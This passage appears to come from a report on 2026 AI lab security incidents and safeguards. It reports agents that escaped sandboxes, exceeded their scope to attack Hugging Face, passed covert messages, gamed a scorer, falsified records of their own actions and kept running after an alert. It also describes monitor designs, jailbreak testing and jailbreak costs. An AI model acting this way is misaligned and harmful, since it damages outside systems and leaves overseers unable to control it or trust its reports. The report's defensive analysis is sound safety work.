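AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. Its other evaluations already had finer network controls. It used to grant internet access by default, but will now require a specific justification. This is a sensible rule because somebody has to decide again for each new model.

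### What Anthropic now asks of its testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It follows the same practices internally:

1. Verify isolation before every evaluation. By default, the environment should be able to reach only the interface through which the model runs. The July incidents happened because both companies assumed that the connection was closed.
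2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first. It should examine the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The real evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so a brief attempt isn't enough.
3. Confirm that each task can be solved. If the target is offline or the task is broken, agents tend to look for other targets.
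4. State the permitted scope, including targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrase it as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. The monitor should know the permitted scope, alert a person and end the run if the model leaves it. A review afterwards can only find harm that has already happened.

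Some evidence suggests that stating the scope helps. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcript suggesting that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 continued despite fairly strong hints, so stating the scope in a prompt doesn't replace closing the connection.

Checking that a task can be solved is hard when no model has solved it, and such tasks are often the most informative tests of a strong model. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. A tester can plant a flaw and confirm that it can be exploited, but the flaw is then artificial. Testing with a real, unpublished flaw requires finding or buying one.

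An easier precaution is to let the model give up on a task. The Opus 4.6 incident began after the model could not abort its task, and OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

Some evaluations will still need internet access. For these, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope. This is the right condition to set, but it is hard to meet.

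### Broken tasks in training

A broken task does more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns from it. If a model can earn its reward only by cheating, training makes it better at cheating.

To test the effect of broken environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is fairly strong evidence that broken environments can cause such behaviour, though it doesn't show that they caused the incidents of 2026.

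By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could collect by cheating. It removed those environments until they were fixed.

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A lab that adds more monitoring also needs enough people to judge the warnings, and at Anthropic those people were the bottleneck.

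### What OpenAI changed in its research environment

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had already tested. They combined several previously unknown flaws in a service they could reach from inside the sandbox. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the agents escaped.

OpenAI rebuilt much of the environment in August. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code, and for software that a model's output could compromise. It designed its network controls so that breaking one service does not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed vulnerable shared services and cut standing permissions.

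Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers every use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a lab has to plan for it when buying hardware.

These changes weren't enough, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On September 20, a model in training got out through the DNS misconfiguration described earlier. It sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The consequences were trivial, but a model attempting something harmful could have used the same opening.

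OpenAI strengthened the environment again before it resumed frontier training on October 1. Its models train in what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages where they can practise searching and browsing without touching a live site. OpenAI describes three barriers around the models: a sandbox that limits what a model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet.

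OpenAI tested the barriers by having teams of its strongest hacking models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the attacking agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network limits.

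ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's overall conclusion that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This limited claim does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or that a monitor would have to catch. It also covers only the models that did the attacking, and a stronger model may find more routes.

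OpenAI has therefore reserved computing power for continuous attacks of this kind and made them part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. It intends to restore wider internet access when its other safeguards justify doing so, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what would justify it.

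### What several layers add

Anthropic acknowledges that before July it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That can be enough for a weak model, which may never find a gap in the configuration. A stronger model tries more routes and keeps going for longer, so a mistake that did no harm for a year can suddenly cause problems.

Suppose a sandbox has a 10% chance of failing at some point in a large evaluation. If the lab adds a monitor and a model trained to respect its scope, and each of these also fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. This assumes that the failures are independent. If there is also a chance `c` that a single cause defeats every layer at once, the total is:

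`P = c + (1 − c) × p1 × p2 × p3`

Here `p1`, `p2` and `p3` are the layers' separate chances of failing. With `c` at only 2%, `P` is about 2.1%, or 21 times as high as before. A fourth layer would barely help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how a model and its monitors can fail for the same reason. Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the old transcripts. They missed the PyPI attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. At AISI, the alert came from network traffic, which looks the same regardless of the model's reasoning. A lab therefore gets more from two monitors if they check different evidence rather than the same text.

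Layers also become less reliable as models improve. If a more capable model raises each layer's chance of failure from 10% to 30%, the chance that all three independent layers fail rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. That is still far lower than the 30% for a single layer, but it is 27 times higher than before. The lab therefore has to test the layers again for each model, and test them together.

The September escape shows why the check has to cover stopping the run as well as raising the alert. A reviewer saw the alert quickly, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

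### Testing whether a model stays within its limits

The model's own behaviour is one of the layers, and OpenAI has tried to measure it. The company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of them impossible, and put them in a simulated environment with tempting security weaknesses. A model could work on the task or go after the surrounding infrastructure, which was off limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after the infrastructure in 56% of trials. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

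Both models faced the same test, so this is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that situation. It also shows that Astra didn't improve by giving up, and that the tendency is common in Sol under these conditions. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not describe normal use, where the safeguards are on.

Astra's result of zero is harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic's first review found incidents in about one run in 23,500. Ruling out a rate that low would take roughly 70,000 trials with no misbehavior, and the result would hold only for situations like those in the test.

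In AISI's simulated tests, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, so OpenAI's result of zero doesn't mean that Astra stays within its limits in every situation.

Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A lab shouldn't rely on this as a sign that they would behave well on real systems, because Mythos 5 had stated the same thing while it was attacking real ones.

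## Detecting an incident and stopping it in time

A capable model will sometimes get past the barriers around it, so a lab also has to notice this and stop the model before it does serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents it was testing had regained access to the internet. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, and at least twice they knew enough to stop the agents.

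### What a response plan has to settle

A response plan records decisions that a lab makes in advance, while its staff have time to think. One of these is which signals count as an incident. This is difficult in a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to scan networks and break into systems, and may set off ordinary security alarms when nothing is wrong. A better signal is contact with a system outside the permitted scope, which the lab can treat as an incident however harmless it looks. OpenAI is now drawing up triggers of this kind. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls.

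The plan also has to specify who gets the alert and who may stop a run. Security staff can recognise an intrusion, but the researchers who trained the model are more likely to know whether its behaviour is normal, so a serious alert should reach both. Many people should be allowed to stop a run, because finding a senior manager at night wastes time, but permission to restart one can be limited to far fewer, since a premature restart may repeat the incident.

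A time limit decides what happens when nobody is sure. Without one, staff may keep investigating while the agents keep working.

The lab also needs to notify outsiders, because the owners of an affected system have to revoke stolen credentials and the makers of flawed software have to fix it. The police and regulators may also need a report. The plan should therefore list contacts and the person who approves the message.

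Finally, the lab has to decide what it must show before work resumes. Repairing the flaw the model used isn't enough if the model can find another, so the lab should also be able to explain how the model got out, confirm that it has removed anything the model left behind, and have monitoring that would catch a second attempt.

Preparing the tools for an investigation also helps. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

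### How drills test the plan

The easiest drill to organize is a discussion in which the lab gives its on-call staff the facts of an imaginary incident, one at a time, and asks what they would do. This can reveal that two teams each expect the other to act, or that nobody is sure who is allowed to stop an expensive training run.

A live drill is more realistic. Someone adds a harmless imitation of dangerous behaviour to a real run without warning the people on duty, and the lab measures how long they take to get the alert, reach a decision and stop the run. The lab should also check that every copy of the model has stopped. A drill that included a real shutdown might have found the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before the September DNS incident.

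Some drills should happen at inconvenient times. The three security alerts that OpenAI's staff investigated before and during the Hugging Face incident all came on weekends. The decisive one arrived on a Sunday, at about five in the morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Hugging Face was also attacked over a weekend, and has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

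OpenAI is adding decoys and automated probes that regularly test its monitoring. These can show whether an alert goes off, but not how people respond to it. In June, OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert, and the people who investigated it let the run continue.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through a package server inside OpenAI's network. In May, agents in training began using this server to leave each other messages, and on May 26 they used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not understand how significant this was.

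By June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation had gained administrator access to the server. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later brought a rebuilt version online. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

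Agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8 and set up a new message board that evening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

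According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check their method too. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

From July 11 to July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

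Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. A security tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

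### Where the time went

The length of the delay depends on when OpenAI could first have acted.

| Starting point | Until the decisive alert (July 19) | Until the breach of Hugging Face (July 11) | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice disallowed internet access, around May 26 | 54 days | 46 days | Escalation |
| Responders investigate the alert, June 27 | 22 days | 14 days | Judgement |
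| Agents regain internet access, July 8 | 11 days | 3 days | Detection |

From July 8 onwards, the main problem was detection, since OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover these evaluations. About 98% of the time between the agents' return to the internet and the first attempt to stop them passed before the alert. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, with the help of AI that separated real signals from routine noise. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that most of the agents' 17,600 actions there failed. These failures left a lot of evidence of the attack.

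The earlier delays are harder to excuse because people had seen the activity. In May, the information didn't reach the people who needed it. In June, responders understood much of what the agents were doing and decided to let it continue. The response on July 5 was better, since responders removed the agents' access and repaired the server within about a day. But they treated the problem mainly as a compromised server, when the agents that had compromised it were about to start work again. The repairs kept those agents off the internet for less than three days.

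Some of this is only obvious in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers, and OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. But the responders in June didn't have to predict an attack on another company to have reason to stop the evaluation. They had found agents moving through a network where they didn't belong, and stopping and restarting an evaluation causes fairly little disruption. OpenAI could act when it recognised an escape. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

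The delay in May might also have made the later attack more likely, because the internal research model that led the attack was in training while the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose during one of the training runs that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded some forms of cheating. Letting a training run continue after an incident may therefore teach the model behaviour that causes another incident.

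Containment was also slow. Responders began stopping the evaluation five hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had already read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had issued it. To shut down a model completely, a lab also needs to know where all the copies are. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another copy still running.

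The agents also made the evidence less reliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases it saw were small tests, intended to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors used, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Investigators should compare a model's transcript with separate records, such as network traffic.

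### Whether OpenAI's product safeguards would have prevented it

On September 1, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This conclusion came from retrospective tests. OpenAI's technical report describes three relevant results:

- The filters that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged high-risk output in the ExploitGym runs.
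- The software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold, as ChatGPT's did.
- An automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

The filters are the least useful of these because they would have blocked much of the test itself.

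The Codex result is impressive, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If only a hundredth as many had joined the message board, there would still have been about 12. Those 12 would probably have achieved much less, since the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries. But a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others.

The automatic reviewer is more convincing because the attack required many dangerous actions. Suppose the reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten, and an attack needs five in a row to get through. If the misses are independent, the attack succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. Agents that retry constantly and tell each other what worked would succeed more often, though each blocked action would also give the lab a chance to notice them.

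Together, these safeguards would probably have stopped this attack. The evidence that they would stop a different attack is weaker because OpenAI chose the tests after it knew what had happened, and it called some of the results preliminary. METR did not check the claim because the terms of its investigation excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response.

OpenAI believes that if the monitoring it had in place by August had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have given the team enough time to prevent the breach by stopping the run. However, the June alert also came in time, and the team did not stop the run then.

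If OpenAI is right about its product safeguards, it already had the means to prevent the attack but was not using them where the attack began. Safeguards that a lab adds only at release protect the public from customers' misuse and the released model's mistakes, but they do nothing about a model still in training. The research model that led this attack was never going to be released, so it would never have received these safeguards.

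A lab has to turn off some safeguards during a hacking test, but it can keep the ones that don't distort the measurement. A monitor that stops a model from attacking an unrelated company affects the model's score on the assigned task only by preventing it from cheating.

### OpenAI's new rules for alerts

OpenAI published new rules on August 18, and its monitoring now works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated systems. These systems examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour, or attempts to defeat safeguards.

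OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the safety, security and research teams all get an urgent alert, day or night. OpenAI then expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The last rule is the most important change. In June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to let it continue. The June alert was clearly not a false alarm, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had received the highest priority. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how the monitoring ranks alerts.

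The two 30-minute limits can add up to an hour, and they cover only part of the delay. The full time is:

`T = notice + alert + decide + stop`

Here `notice` is the time until monitoring detects the activity, and `stop` is the time needed to shut it down after the decision. OpenAI's limits apply to `alert` and `decide`. In July, `notice` was 11 days. In the September DNS incident, the alert came quickly, but `stop` brought the total to more than two hours. Shortening one step may barely reduce the total if another step is much slower.

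This monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, which is substantial but small compared with having to halt research for weeks after an incident.

OpenAI is also working on clearer rules for who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company. After July, it let each evaluation restart only if it met new conditions for its network, instructions, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off.

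### False alarms

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is:

`share real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)`

In this formula, `b` is the share of runs that are dangerous, `s` is the share of dangerous runs the monitor catches, and `f` is the share of harmless runs it flags.

Suppose a lab monitors a million runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce about 1,009 alerts, and only nine would be real. If each alert took one person half an hour to review, the lab would need about 63 people working eight-hour shifts every day. They would probably start to dismiss alerts too quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with warnings about faulty training environments.

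Adding monitoring stages helps a great deal. If a second monitor removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 19 alerts remain, and nearly half are real. One person could handle them in a little over a workday. But the second monitor misses some of the dangerous runs, so the lab would catch an average of 8.6 of the 10 instead of 9.

How many false alarms a lab should accept depends on how disruptive a pause is. Pausing an evaluation wastes a few hours of work, while pausing a large training run can leave thousands of chips idle. A false alarm can also interrupt customers' legitimate work. A lab can therefore be quick to pause its evaluations, which are also where the July attack started.

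### Whether people can respond quickly enough

The new limits would have been fast enough to prevent much of the harm in July. The agents took nearly 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face machine across several clusters. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

But some important steps were much quicker. At 04:35 UTC on July 11, an agent uploaded the file that began the breach. Within 29 minutes, live credentials for Hugging Face were on the agents' message board, so an alert that took the full 30 minutes would have come too late to keep them from spreading. On June 26, agents created their own administrator account 13 minutes after gaining administrator access.

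Agents can also work in parallel. In one hour, 700 agents do 700 hours of work, or about four months of full-time work for one person. Agents wasted many of those hours by duplicating or disrupting each other's work. Better coordination or a more capable model would make each minute of delay in stopping them more harmful.

For the most serious alerts, software should therefore pause the run immediately and leave people to decide whether to resume it. A mistaken pause would waste some computing time, but waiting for a person to respond could expose another company's credentials. OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers an alert quickly, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

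Automatic shutdown works only if the monitoring recognises the attack, and the monitoring may itself be a target. Shutdown also can't undo what agents have already done elsewhere. In July, agents left software running on Hugging Face's machines. Stopping OpenAI's evaluation would not have removed that software, so people would still have had to call Hugging Face.

### How soon a lab has to report an incident

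California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery to report, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm and start when a company learns that its model was involved.

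| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
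| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25 under the EU code's five-day limit and by August 4 under SB 53's 15-day limit. It is unclear whether either rule applied. The EU code mainly covers models on the European market, and the model that led the attack was only for internal research.

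Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The threshold is high because most of the law's definition requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

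The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that falsified records of their own actions might fit part of that description. LawAI, which analyses AI law, found it far from clear whether the incident triggered reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois.

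OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a legal duty to disclose, particularly when the victim doesn't know who attacked it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to find out.

Even with a lower threshold, a lab with poor monitoring could overlook an attack for months without missing a deadline, because the deadlines start only when the lab discovers an incident. A duty to report near misses would help, since labs would have to investigate early signs and not only the harm that follows. If such a duty had covered models that reach the internet from environments meant to be sealed, OpenAI would have had something to report in late May, about six weeks before the breach of Hugging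 Face.

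## Before release: testing misuse safeguards and giving outside defenders time

When a lab releases a model, millions of people can use it, and the lab's safeguards have to stop the some who will want help with an attack. But even good safeguards only delay attacks, because other developers will probably have models with similar abilities within months and may protect them less well. Before releasing a model that can break into well-defended systems, a lab should therefore also ask whether the people who maintain the world's software can fix its vulnerabilities in time.

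### The layers that limit misuse

Every safeguard misses something, so labs combine several. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests for help breaking into a company's network. Fast classifiers also scan the conversation and the model's internal activity for anything related to hacking or biological and chemical weapons. They pass what they find to a slower model, which can block the answer.

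OpenAI watches accounts as well as conversations. If an account keeps triggering the filters, OpenAI can make Astra refuse a wider range of that account's requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. Only vetted users get help with the more sensitive security and biology work, and some requests are off limits even to them.

The last layer is investigating attacks after they happen. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking requests and spread them across several accounts, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time may miss the pattern. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch such attacks. It also aims to have a system by January 1, 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human help.

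### What a refusal rate leaves out

The simplest test is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88% to 94%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (54% to 64%), so chance doesn't explain the difference.

But the design favoured Astra. OpenAI had AI attackers write prompts to get past its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and it refused only 10% of the most severe biology prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, but the rest may have resembled prompts Astra was trained on.

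OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers, so a real user would have to get past more than the model's refusals. A real attacker can also keep trying, however. If the model refuses each attempt with probability `r`, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of `n` attempts succeeds is:

`P = 1 − r^n`

At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker would have a 36% chance of success within five attempts and an 83% chance within 20. Against Sol, the chance would be 93% within five attempts. If refusals were the only layer, Astra's much better score would delay a persistent attacker by perhaps an hour.

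An attacker gains nothing by repeating a request that the model always refuses. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on one request after another, and the average refusal rate then matters very little.

OpenAI therefore also used attackers that adapt to the model's answers. Astra passed this test only if it withstood every attempt the attacker's resources allowed, and it did better than earlier models. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks automatically, using about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search. The search found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them require substantial resources.

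### How much work it takes to defeat the safeguards

The effort an attacker needs is more informative than a refusal rate. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. They needed at least 33 hours each, and about 50 on average. Their jailbreaks also tended to make the answers less detailed.

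In 2025, Anthropic's bounty programme offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If nobody claims the bounty, that is some evidence that the safeguards are strong, but a criminal who expects to earn more than $26,000 from an attack has little reason to report the jailbreak.

Government testers have sometimes been much faster. AISI needed about six hours to defeat the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says the time needed to defeat some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, although every system eventually failed. More capable models were barely more resistant, so labs can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become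 more capable.

AI is also reducing the human effort needed to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's automated search, described earlier, took only a day or two to match what people had found in weeks or months. Anthropic tested it on eight questions from its bounties, against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, and it beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations.

A safeguard that takes a person 50 hours to get past may therefore take a well-equipped attacker far less time. How much less is unclear, because Anthropic has not yet published a detailed account of the system, and an outsider might not have the same computing power or knowledge of the classifiers.

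The delay needed depends on the attack. Anthropic assumed in 2025 that someone building a chemical or biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It could often fix a jailbreak within one to 10 days, so the attacker would probably lose access partway through. Hacking can be much quicker. Astra built its attack on a public browser in under two days, so a criminal with a working jailbreak could finish before the lab fixed it.

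### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Labs usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which doesn't help anyone compare companies. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four companies' models with the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 attacks built from 67 known techniques. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

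The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got the model to give substantial help with at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped it if it failed on most of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
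|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of defeating Grok 4.5's safeguards at $24 for hacking alone. Its prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

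Grading errors can't explain differences this large. People checked 600 responses and found that the automated graders had missed about 24% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. If anything, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

The zeros don't rule out a large number of working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3%, at a 95% confidence level. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would mean about 300,000 jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be the most effective against strong safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had found one earlier in the year. OpenAI may have fixed that flaw before FAR.AI's test, but the two results suggest that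 a skilled tester can find what a standard set of attacks misses.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help a real attacker. A less capable model that has been jailbroken may be less dangerous than a more capable one that is harder to jailbreak. Still, anyone whom Claude refuses can try Grok for little money. The safeguards on the best-protected model therefore prevent only the harm that attackers couldn't do with a less protected one.

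The developers of Grok and Gemini could probably close much of this gap, since their competitors have published descriptions of defences that work. But FAR.AI thinks the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A lab that starts only when its model becomes dangerous may not have its safeguards ready in time, even if it can copy much of the design.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

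A lab that doubts its safeguards can give a model to defenders first. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

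The partners found flaws quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by May 22. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

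### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it, and write and test a patch, which users then have to install. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps still depend heavily on people.

The problem is clearest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published a running count of the results. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

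| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
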